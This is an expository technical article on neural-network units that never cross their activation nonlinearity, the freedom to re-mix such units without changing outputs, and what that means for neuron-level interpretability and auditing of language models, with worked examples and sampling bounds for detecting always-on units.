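# Neurons that never cross their nonlinearity and the limits of neuron-level analysis

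## What a neuron computes and when its nonlinearity matters

A neuron in an artificial neural network, also called a unit, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. Without this curve, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear map. But some units in trained networks only receive sums in a range where the curve is straight. On the data the network sees, a linear map could replace such a unit, and an engineer could swap a group of these units for many other groups with the same combined effect. This complicates the study of networks one neuron at a time, which many researchers do when they check language models for safety.

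### The two-layer block

The neurons in question sit in a block of two layers, which computes

output = B f(Ax + a) + c

Here x is the input vector. The matrix A has one row for each unit, and row Aᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i. The unit's pre-activation is zᵢ = Aᵢ·x + aᵢ, where aᵢ is the i-th entry of the bias vector a. The activation function f acts on each pre-activation separately. Column Bᵢ of the matrix B holds the unit's outgoing weights, and c is a constant vector. The output is c plus the sum of Bᵢ f(zᵢ) over all units. Each unit therefore adds a fixed direction, scaled by one number that depends on the input.

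Every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains such a block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. In that paper, the block has 2,048 units between input and output vectors of 512 coordinates, and it runs separately at each position in the text. Attention, the other main part of a layer, moves information between positions. Residual connections add each part's output to its input, which is x for the MLP, so the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Unit i of the MLP contributes to that sum along the direction Bᵢ.

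The word "neuron" normally refers only to the hidden units. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it as one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward layer, which excludes coordinates of the residual stream. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated units, which multiply the activated value by a second linear function of the input. This multiplication is a further source of nonlinearity.

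### Three activation functions

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). It is zero for negative z and has slope one for positive z, so its slope changes only at z = 0.

GELU looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed SiLU for game-playing agents. SiLU is z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and has the same general shape as GELU with a wider bend. As z increases, SiLU falls to about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises and slowly approaches the ReLU line.

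| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.000 | 5.985 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel emphasize that GELU is curved even for positive inputs, where ReLU is straight. This curvature fades quickly as inputs grow. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives a root-mean-square gap of about 0.127 between GELU and ReLU when the pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution. Nearly all of that gap comes from inputs within two or three units of zero. SiLU approaches a straight line more slowly. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) treats SiLU as z times a gate that rises steadily between 0 and 1. Because the gate never reaches 1, SiLU stays below z for all positive inputs.

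A ReLU unit can be exactly linear on its data, while a GELU or SiLU unit can only be approximately linear. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so a GELU unit whose pre-activations all fall in a narrow window around zero is also nearly linear, with a slope of about one half. This doesn't apply to a ReLU unit whose pre-activations fall on both sides of zero, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 there however narrow the window is.

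### Linear, dead and near-linear units

A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. At exactly zero, both pieces of the function give the same output, so either label works. The unit switches when the sign changes from one input to another. Whether it ever switches depends on the inputs, so any claim about switching must specify the data distribution it covers, which for a language model could be every token position in a large sample of web text. A unit may stay on throughout that sample but turn off for some inputs in source code.

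A *linear unit* is one whose output is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant) on the whole data distribution. For ReLU, this means a unit that is always on. A *dead unit* is a ReLU unit that is always off. Its output is the constant zero, which is trivially affine, but it belongs in a separate class because it contributes nothing and can be deleted.

Both terms describe how a unit behaves across inputs, not on a single one. On any single input to any ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, and the units that are on together form one linear map. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) uses this fact to explain individual predictions. A linear unit is much rarer, because it has to stay on the same straight piece of its activation function across all the data.

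In practice the data distribution is a finite sample. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, builds a table with one row per neuron and one column per input, and enters a 1 wherever the neuron is on. A row of zeros means the neuron is dead on the sample, and a row of ones means it is always active, so it "acts as a linear element on this sample". Kutomanov warns that a large share of always-active neurons may mean the sample has too little variety. Occasionally the weights are enough to determine this without a sample. A ReLU unit can never switch off if its inputs, weights and bias are all non-negative, and *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) bases its method on this fact.

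Large samples tend to contain exceptions, so the definition needs a tolerance. A unit is always on up to ε if it is off with probability at most ε on the data distribution, and dead up to ε if it is on with probability at most ε. Work on optimization with neural networks calls the two exact cases stably active and stably inactive. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that treating a unit as stable when it is stable for only almost all inputs is an approximation that may reduce accuracy.

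The probability ε does not determine how large the loss is. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) gives the exact error. For a unit with outgoing weight o, replacing relu(z) by z changes the output by −o·relu(−z), which is zero whenever the unit is on and grows in proportion to how far the pre-activation falls below zero. Two units that are each off on one input in a thousand have the same ε. But if the first has a pre-activation of −0.01 on that input and the second has one of −40, then with equal outgoing weights the second replacement causes an error four thousand times as large. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may care about that input.

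Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks to rework directly from the weights, without training. In one family of tasks, the signs of the weights and inputs guaranteed that certain units could never switch off, and the model passed all 70 scored instances. In another, built on photo classifiers, the model guessed that units were always active instead of checking, and this was the main cause of failure.

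A *near-linear unit* is one that an affine function matches within a stated error, though not exactly. One way to state the error is to find the straight line αz + β that best fits f(z) on the data and require the mean squared misfit to stay below a fraction δ of the variance of f(z). Whether a unit qualifies depends heavily on δ. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is normally distributed around zero, the unit is off half the time, yet the best line, with slope one half, still accounts for about 73% of the variance of its output. This unit therefore counts as near-linear with a tolerance of 30% but not with a tolerance of 1%. Calling a unit "nearly linear" without giving δ tells the reader very little, and it is a different claim from saying that the unit almost never switches.

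Both claims are about single units, and neither is equivalent to saying that a linear map could replace a whole layer. Two ReLU units with pre-activations z and −z and outgoing weights 1 and −1 produce relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so their combined output is linear even though each unit may switch on and off constantly. Conversely, a layer in which most units are linear can still be strongly nonlinear because of the few that are not.

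### Why researchers read single neurons

A layer with m units produces a vector of m numbers, and linear algebra alone does not make the m coordinate axes more meaningful than any other set of directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. If we apply an invertible matrix M to every embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them, the model behaves identically although each coordinate now holds something different, so it would make no sense to ask what a particular coordinate means.

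When an activation function works on each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does, mixing the coordinates beforehand generally cannot be undone afterwards, because the ReLU has clipped the mixtures instead of the original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues write that this "breaks the symmetry" between directions. The coordinate axes become a *privileged basis*, a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from other directions. They use the word "neuron" only for directions in a privileged basis, which they say a transformer's MLP layers have and its residual stream lacks.

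Experiments support this idea. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the pre-activations of its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this layer by layer through the network. In a purely linear network, the later layers could learn the inverse rotation. In this network they could not, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small image autoencoders with activation functions that bend along directions other than the coordinate axes. After training, the internal representations clustered around the new directions and did not align with the ordinary axes. These networks are small, but the result ties the special status of neurons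 to the activation function rather than to coordinates in general.

A language model provides further evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that choose a verb agreeing with its subject. A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour while the experimenter holds everything else at its average value. Circuits made of hidden units, the coordinates of f(Ax + a), were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the block's output, after B has mixed the units together. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 hidden units were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis explains these results.

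A given neuron may still lack a clear meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf note that when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they predicted the neuron's activity. Elhage and colleagues consider a privileged basis only the minimal condition for asking what a neuron means.

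### Auditing by neuron, and where its justification runs out

Neuron-based auditing means inspecting single units to make claims about a model, such as that it represents a certain concept or that a certain unit drives a certain behaviour. An auditor collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, ablates the unit (fixes its output at zero or at its average) to see what changes, or has a language model describe the unit.

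These steps now run automatically and at scale, and some projects extend them from single neurons to small groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) combines all three steps for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each group, a language model receives up to 100 text excerpts that the group helps to explain, and Llama's top three predictions before and after ablation of the group. It then writes one sentence on what the group does.

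There is no reason to choose a linear unit's direction over any other, but an auditor could carry out every one of these steps without noticing. The unit still has top-activating inputs, ablating it still changes the output, and a language model will still find something to write about it. On the data, f(z) = z for every linear unit, so a group of them contributes the sum of the terms Bᵢ(Aᵢ·x + aᵢ), which is a two-layer linear network. Brown and colleagues point out that a single neuron in such a network could represent any arbitrary feature while the output stayed the same. The argument with M and M⁻¹ applies to the group just as it applies to word embeddings. The layer's activation function does not break the symmetry between these units' directions, because it is linear over the inputs they receive. This conclusion is exact for ReLU units wherever the whole group stays on, and it holds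 for near-linear GELU and SiLU units up to the error of the straight-line fit.

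## Why a group of linear units can be rewritten in any basis

In factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones, rotating the hidden variables doesn't change how well they fit the data. This is known as the rotation problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) extends it to neural networks. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a linear network leaves the output unchanged, because the two cancel, as they do for word embeddings. Shalizi thinks that if real networks have anything like this problem, it is a good reason not to interpret single units. One unit might represent a grandmother's face, but there would be equivalent networks in which no single unit does.

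Shalizi offers this only as a hunch for ordinary networks, because nonlinearities complicate the argument. It holds exactly for units that never switch, provided the units that replace them also stay on.

### The change of basis, step by step

If k ReLU units are on for every input in the data distribution, their activations are u = Ax + a and their contribution to the block's output is Bu, where A, a and B now contain only the rows, entries and columns for these units.

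Now choose any invertible k × k matrix C and define v = Cu. Each entry of v is a mixture of the old activations. Since v = (CA)x + Ca, a layer can compute it directly, with incoming weights CA and biases Ca. If the outgoing weights become BC⁻¹, the contribution to the output is

BC⁻¹v = BC⁻¹Cu = Bu,

which is what it was before.

However, the new units also have a ReLU, so the network passes on relu(v) instead of v. The two are equal only if no entry of v is negative on the data. The simplest way to guarantee this is to choose a matrix C with no negative entries. Every new pre-activation is then positive, because it is a sum of positive numbers with non-negative weights, and at least one weight is positive since an invertible matrix has no row of zeros.

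This guarantee doesn't cover rotations. The rows of a rotation matrix are perpendicular, and two rows without negative entries can be perpendicular only if they are never both nonzero in the same column. A rotation without negative entries can therefore only relabel the units. Every other rotation subtracts some activations from others, so the results may well be negative even when all the activations are positive.

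The biases can keep the new units positive. Adding a constant sᵢ to the bias of each new unit gives v = Cu + s, and a large enough sᵢ keeps that unit positive on all the data. The outgoing weights turn this shift into a constant BC⁻¹s in the output, which can be subtracted from the output bias c. A large enough shift exists whenever the pre-activations are bounded on the data, as they always are on a finite sample. If each uⱼ lies between lⱼ and hⱼ, then the i-th mixture is at least the sum of Cᵢⱼlⱼ over the positive entries of row i of C plus the sum of Cᵢⱼhⱼ over the negative ones. Most current language models also normalize the vector that enters the MLP, which bounds the pre-activations for every possible input. A layer without bias terms generally cannot cancel the shift, so it permits only mixtures that stay positive without one.

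A group of linear units thus has *rotation freedom*, meaning that invertible mixtures of the units, including rotations, can replace them without changing the network's output on the data. The two versions may differ on other inputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these data-dependent symmetries from structural ones, which hold for all inputs. The structural symmetries of a two-layer network depend on its activation function. Any function that acts on each unit separately allows permutations of the units, ReLU also allows rescaling, and a linear function allows every invertible matrix. Always-on units in a ReLU layer have this largest set of symmetries, but only on the data.

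### An example with two units

Let the input have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both between −3 and 3. Two ReLU units have pre-activations u₁ = x₁ + 5 and u₂ = x₂ + 5. Both stay between 2 and 8, so each unit always outputs its pre-activation unchanged. The output of the network is 2u₁ + u₂.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the mixtures (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₂ − u₁)/√2. The first stays between about 2.83 and 11.31. The second ranges from −4.24 to 4.24, so a ReLU would clip it whenever x₁ exceeds x₂. Adding 5 keeps it positive, between 0.76 and 9.24. The new outgoing weights are 3/√2 and −1/√2, and the output bias becomes 5/√2, or about 3.54, to cancel the shift.

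The table compares the two versions, with the last two rows evaluated at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2.

| | Old unit 1 | Old unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| Weight on x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Bias | 5 | 5 | 7.071 | 5 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 1 | 2.121 | −0.707 |
| Activation | 6 | 3 | 6.364 | 2.879 |
| Contribution to output | 12 | 3 | 13.5 | −2.036 |

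The old network's output at this point is 12 + 3 = 15. The new network's output is 13.5 − 2.036 + 3.536, which is also 15. Without the shift, the second new unit would have a pre-activation of −2.12, the ReLU would set it to zero, and the network would output 13.5.

A researcher who looked at each unit's most strongly activating inputs would describe the two networks differently. Old unit 2 responds to a large x₂ and raises the output, while new unit 2 responds when x₂ exceeds x₁ and lowers the output. The effect of ablating a single unit also changes with the basis. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would not favour either network, because this sum is 7 in both, excluding biases. Any rotation would leave the penalty unchanged, because rotations preserve sums of squares.

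The two networks agree only where the new units stay on. At x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = −4.5, outside the stated range, both old units are on but the second new unit is off, so the old network outputs 19.5 and the new one outputs 18.54. A larger shift would keep the second new unit on over a wider range. Some mixtures with negative coefficients need no shift. For example, u₂ − 0.2u₁ never falls below 0.4 within the stated range.

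### What stays the same

The matrix C cancels from the product of outgoing and incoming weights, since (BC⁻¹)(CA) = BA. The total constant, Ba + c, also stays the same once the output bias absorbs the shift. In the example, BA is the row (2, 1) and the constant is 15 in both versions. On the data, the group contributes only the affine map with matrix BA and constant Ba + c to the network's output.

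Suppose that the k rows of A are linearly independent, and so are the k columns of B. Then any group of k linear units that computes the same map has weights CA and BC⁻¹ for some invertible C. Let A′ and B′ be the weights of such a group, so that B′A′ = BA. This product has rank k, so A′ and B′ must have rank k too. The rows of A and the rows of A′ both span the row space of the product. Hence A′ = CA for some invertible C, and it follows that B′ = BC⁻¹. All versions of the group therefore take their input from the same k-dimensional subspace and write their output into the same k-dimensional subspace, and they differ only in the choice of axes within these subspaces.

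When the ranks are lower, there is even more freedom. If two linear units have identical outgoing weights, only the sum of their incoming weights matters, so adding any vector to one unit's incoming weights and subtracting it from the other's doesn't change the output. This can change the subspace from which the group takes its input. The number of units isn't fixed either, because a group whose product BA has rank r needs only r units. In a large enough group, the rank is always lower than the number of units. For example, the original transformer has 512 input coordinates, so the incoming weights of any 513 hidden units are linearly dependent.

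If the inputs lie in a subspace, the weights may have further freedom to change. Parts of the weights that point out of that subspace don't affect the outputs on the data, so even BA can change there. Bürgin and colleagues show how, in this case, units that receive only some of the input coordinates may still be able to compute everything that the others can. For example, a unit without access to one pixel of an image could recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels.

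If a layer has only one linear unit, C is a nonzero number. If C is positive, this is ordinary rescaling. If C is negative, the unit changes sign and needs a bias shift. For example, the unit x₁ + 5 with outgoing weight 2 becomes 5 − x₁ with outgoing weight −2, and the output bias rises by 20. If the rest of the layer is unchanged, the unit therefore keeps its incoming and outgoing directions up to scale and sign. An auditor can say that this unit carries information about x₁, but not that a high activation in itself means anything different from a low one. With two or more linear units, even the individual directions are not fixed.

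To avoid depending on individual units, researchers often record a whole layer's activation vector for each input and measure how similar these vectors are. Rotations and constant shifts preserve the distances between the vectors, but most other invertible matrices do not. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found that even networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns. They trained small ReLU networks on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and obtained two families of solutions. By adding a hidden unit with no effect on the output, then copying and rescaling it, they pushed the similarity pattern of one solution towards that of the other family. The added units were not linear, so the experiment concerns redundancy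 in general. It does show that comparing whole layers removes the dependence on the choice of axes but not on every arbitrary choice in the weights.

### Units that switch together

Some units that do switch allow a weaker version of the same freedom. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls ReLU units *synchronized* if they are on for exactly the same inputs in the data. Every unit in a layer belongs to exactly one block of synchronized units, which may contain only that unit. The always-on units form one block.

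Let r(x) be 1 when a block is on and 0 when it is off. The block's activations are r(x)u, and its contribution to the output is r(x)Bu. Replacing u by Cu and B by BC⁻¹ preserves this contribution if the mixtures switch together with the original units. A non-negative invertible C guarantees that they do, because it turns positive numbers into positive mixtures and negative numbers into negative ones. For a whole layer, Bushnaq and colleagues arrange the matrices of the blocks along the diagonal of one large matrix:

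C = diag(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

All entries outside these blocks are zero, so a unit mixes only with units that are synchronized with it.

The bias shift that makes rotations possible for always-on units fails for synchronized units. Suppose two synchronized units have pre-activations (2, 1) on one input, (1, 2) on a second and (−1, −3) on a third. The mixture u₂ − u₁ equals −1, 1 and −2 on these inputs, and a shift of 1 turns these values into 0, 2 and −1. On the first two inputs, the ReLU leaves the shifted values unchanged and the output bias can remove the shift. On the third input, the new unit is off, as it should be, but the output bias still subtracts the shift, so the output is wrong by the unit's outgoing weight. Always-on units avoid this error because their shift reaches the output on every input, whereas here it does so only when the block is on.

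Bushnaq and colleagues also count the free parameters, summing over all the blocks in a layer. A block of n synchronized units adds n², one for each entry of its matrix. The entries must be non-negative, which restricts their values but does not reduce the count. A unit with no synchronized partner adds 1, for the usual freedom to rescale it. In a layer of eight units that all switch differently, the total is 8. If four are always on and the other four each have their own pattern, it is 16 + 4 = 20, and if all eight are always on, it is 64. When the pre-activations of a block are linearly dependent over the dataset, they replace n with the dimension of the space the pre-activations span, because n² would count some freedoms twice.

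The same freedom can make weights look simpler. If some k × k part of the incoming weights A is invertible, choosing C as its inverse turns that part into the identity matrix, so each new unit has a nonzero weight on only one of these k inputs. For always-on units with bias shifts, this works whenever such a part exists. Bushnaq and colleagues apply it to all synchronized blocks, but the inverse may contain negative entries, and then the mixtures may no longer switch on and off with the block. Because the weights of a linear group are easy to make sparser without changing what the network does, sparse weights alone are weak evidence that a linear unit's direction matters. The paper's main practical proposal, a coordinate system called the Interaction Basis, deals with two other redundancies, linear dependence among activations and linear dependence among gradients.

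Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact synchronization to be common in real models. They call units approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs, and estimate that changing the basis of such units raises the loss in proportion to a measure of how much they differ. That estimate is an average over the data, so the error on a rare input could still be large.

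### How linear units absorb a sign flip

Linear units also make the switching units around them less certain. The identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, by which two switching units can form a linear pair, can be rearranged as

relu(z) = z + relu(−z).

A switching unit with pre-activation z and outgoing weights o contributes o·relu(z), which equals o·relu(−z) + o·z. The first term is the contribution of a unit with its incoming weights and bias negated, which is on exactly where the original unit was off. The second term is an affine function of the input, which linear units can supply.

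A third unit in the earlier example makes this concrete. Let its pre-activation be x₁ − x₂ and its outgoing weight 1, so that the output is 2u₁ + u₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ − x₂ = u₁ − u₂, the identity turns this into

3u₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁).

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the first version gives 12 + 3 + 3 = 18, and the second gives 18 + 0 = 18. The switching unit is on when x₁ is larger in the first version and when x₂ is larger in the second, so the inputs that activate it most strongly are opposite cases. Only the boundary where it switches, x₁ = x₂, is the same in both. The second linear unit has dropped out of the formula in the second version, so an engineer could delete it.

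To absorb the extra term, the linear units must change their product BA to BA + owᵀ, where w is the vector of the switching unit's incoming weights. The existing linear units can do this if w lies in the span of their incoming weights, as in the example, or if o lies in the span of their outgoing weights. Otherwise, one additional linear unit is enough.

Theiss and colleagues describe in general what such changes preserve in a network with one hidden layer. They split each ReLU into a symmetric part and a linear part, relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The symmetric part is the same for z and −z, and depends only on the boundary where the unit switches and the length of its incoming weights. They combine this length with the outgoing weights to get one vector per boundary. The linear parts of all units add up to a single map. According to their theorem, a sequence of function-preserving changes from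 their catalogue connects two networks, possibly with different numbers of units, exactly when both have the same vector for every boundary and the same total linear map. The theorem concerns networks that compute the same function on all inputs, but on data where a unit is always on, |z| equals z, so the whole unit belongs to the linear map.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study linear units whose inputs are all non-negative, as they are in every layer that follows a ReLU layer. On this domain, a unit stays on for every input exactly when its weights and bias are non-negative. They show that, except in networks with superfluous units or special coincidences among the weights, each hidden unit is either linear or has its own switching boundary. The equivalent versions of the network come from choosing which side of each boundary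 is the on side and adjusting the linear units to match. Because the inputs have no upper limit, a bias shift cannot keep a mixture with a negative weight on for every input, so the linear units can be mixed in fewer ways than on bounded data.

They also prove that the symmetries of linear units produce conserved quantities under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. These quantities keep their initial values, so the random initial weights help determine which of the equivalent versions training reaches.

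### When a network's function determines its weights

There is far less freedom to rewrite ReLU units that don't switch together. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts two symmetries for a layer of n ReLU units: each unit can be rescaled by its own positive factor, and the units can be ordered in n! ways. Other mixtures fail when two units switch separately. For example, if the pre-activations are u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the activations are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but a new unit with pre-activation u₁ + u₂ has an activation of 0.

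Researchers call a network's parameters *identifiable* if every other set of parameters that computes the same function differs only by reordering and positive rescaling of the units. Proofs of identifiability rely on the function's creases, where its slope changes. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changes by the matrix BᵢAᵢ where unit i switches on or off. The position of this crease determines the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a scale factor, and the change in slope then determines its outgoing weights up to the matching factor. The crease doesn't show on which side the unit is active, because a unit and its flipped version produce the same change in slope.

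*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses this geometry for deep networks and reviews earlier conditions for shallow ones. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove the most general existence result so far, that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable parameters. Because the set is open, these parameters remain identifiable under small enough changes to the weights. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. Many weight settings of the same architecture may still not be identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar construct examples of such settings in networks with no superfluous units.

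As a consequence, the set of functions that such an architecture can compute has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so its set of functions has 10 dimensions. If all three units are on for every data point, the network computes an affine function of its two inputs on that data, and three numbers describe that function completely.

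Grillo and Montúfar show that a particular network is identifiable by using a condition on the boundaries where units switch. Within some region of input space, each unit's boundary must include a connected piece that crosses the corresponding pieces of all units in the neighbouring layers. Every crossing must also have a visible effect on the output. A later unit's boundary bends where it meets an earlier unit's boundary, and these bends show the order of the layers. In the last hidden layer, it is unclear at first which side of a unit's boundary is the on side. But flipping units there would change the linear part of the function, and for weights without special coincidences, nothing in the layer can cancel that change.

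These theorems assume that two networks agree on all inputs, and a unit that never switches on the data may still switch elsewhere. If the networks need to agree only on the data, each unit must switch within the region the data cover. A never-switching unit has no boundary there, so it produces no crease from which to recover its weights. It can also cancel the linear change caused by flipping a switching unit. For a network with one hidden layer, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) proves that agreement on a bounded set can be enough to determine the weights, up to reordering and rescaling. But that set consists of regions around the boundary of every hidden unit, and data that lie entirely on one side of a boundary do not cover the region around it.

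Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe all the networks that compute the same function on a restricted domain. They translate networks whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1 into formulas of a logic in which truth values can be any number in this range. Apart from certain degenerate networks, two networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other using the axioms of the logic. The result extends to real weights and to inputs in any bounded box. Some of the symmetries exist only because a ReLU never clips on the domain. For example, relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) has two hidden layers, but for x between 0 and 1 the inner ReLU never clips and the whole expression equals x. The weights of the inner layer can then be chosen in different ways, as they can for any linear unit.

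*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), from research that compares artificial networks with brains, gives a positive result for units that switch. It calls a ReLU unit "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Suppose that affine maps convert one network's pre-activations into another's at two neighbouring layers. Then, under the paper's assumptions, each used unit in the earlier layer has its own counterpart in the other network, with the same pre-activation up to a nonzero factor. The factor may be negative, which fits the sign flips described above. The theorem gives no such match for units that don't switch, which the paper treats as part of the surrounding affine map. A task that forces many units to switch therefore makes those units' individual axes meaningful, but not the layer's other axes.

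*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the weights of ReLU networks from their outputs on chosen inputs. The method searches for inputs at which a unit's pre-activation is exactly zero. Always-on units have no such inputs within the limited region that an attacker can query. They act there as a fixed linear map, which the attacker recovers together with the final layer, so Liu and colleagues conclude that "there is no need to identify these neurons individually". They define a network's effective architecture on a region by counting only the units that switch there. This is enough to reproduce the network's outputs on that region, but those outputs do not determine what a particular always-on unit represents, which an auditor may want to know.

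## Finding ReLU units that never switch

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for always-on units by running the model on a sample and recording the sign of every pre-activation. This works on real text and for models of any size, but the sample may miss inputs that turn a unit off. The auditor can also try to prove from the weights that a unit stays on for every input in a stated set. A proof rules out exceptions within that set, but exact methods only work for small networks, and the set usually includes many inputs that the model will never receive. For a claim about a language model on real text, sampling is normally the only option. A proof is worth attempting if the network is small, if the claim concerns a single layer with bounded inputs, or if one exception would matter.

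### Counting signs

One can find units that never switch by counting the inputs on which each unit is on and those on which it is off. In a language model, each token position other than padding counts as one input. It also helps to store each unit's lowest pre-activation and the text that produced it, because the error from treating a unit as linear grows as its pre-activation falls further below zero.

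Suppose a unit is off with probability p on the data distribution. The probability that it is on for all of n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If the unit is on for the whole sample, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on p. For a million independent tokens, the bound is three in a million. A unit at this bound would still be off about 3,000 times in a billion tokens. If the unit is off once in the sample, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it is off twice, to about 6.3/n. A unit that is off a few times may therefore still count as always on within a tolerance ε. The same bounds apply to dead units, with on and off exchanged.

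Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) use counting to study attacks that reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They use a slightly different rate, the probability that a unit's state differs between two independent inputs. This is 2p(1 − p), or about 2p when p is small, so the corresponding bound is 6/n. They interpret a count of zero, even with a billion sampled inputs, as a probability too small to detect, not as proof that the unit never switches.

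### Dependent tokens and many units

Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a language, a subject and a format. A unit that turns off only in chess notation might do so at hundreds of positions in one document and nowhere in the next thousand documents. A million tokens from 1,000 documents therefore give only 1,000 chances to find such a document. If a unit stays on for all of those tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of documents contain a token on which it is off.

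Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by replacing n with n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same document. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, a million tokens are equivalent to about 91,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 to 33 in a million. But a sample in which a unit never switched provides no estimate of ρ for that unit, so the count of documents is safer. An auditor learns more from short passages from many documents than from long passages from a few, although short passages don't show how the unit behaves late in a long context.

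Testing many units at once also produces false positives. If 10,000 units are each off on three tokens in a million, about 500 of them will stay on for a million independent tokens, and the auditor will wrongly list them as always on. When M units are tested on n tokens, an upper bound of ln(20M)/n on the off-rate holds jointly for all units that never switched off, with 95% confidence. For a ReLU model with 307,200 units, as many as GPT-2 XL has, this bound is 15.6/n, so the auditor needs about five times as many tokens as for a single unit to bound the off-rate at three in a million.

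A second sample helps check the list of units that never switched. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. On the training images, 32% of units never switched in the MNIST networks, 41% in the CIFAR-10 networks and 42% in the CIFAR-100 networks. Only 0.6% to 1.2% of these units switched on the test images. Plain counting therefore worked well here, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't show what the units would do on other kinds of image.

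### The margin as a cheap screen

A unit's *margin* is the mean of its pre-activation divided by its standard deviation. A large positive margin suggests the unit is always on, and a large negative one suggests it is dead. Calculating margins takes little compute, because the auditor can get them for every unit in a layer from the mean and covariance of the layer's input. A few thousand tokens may be enough to rule out most units, since a unit with a margin near zero almost certainly switches.

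If the pre-activation follows a normal distribution, the margin also gives the probability that the unit is off. A unit with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 has a margin of 4, so it is off for about 32 inputs in a million. The table compares the normal estimate with the largest probability possible for any distribution with the same margin, which is 1/(1 + margin²) by Cantelli's inequality.

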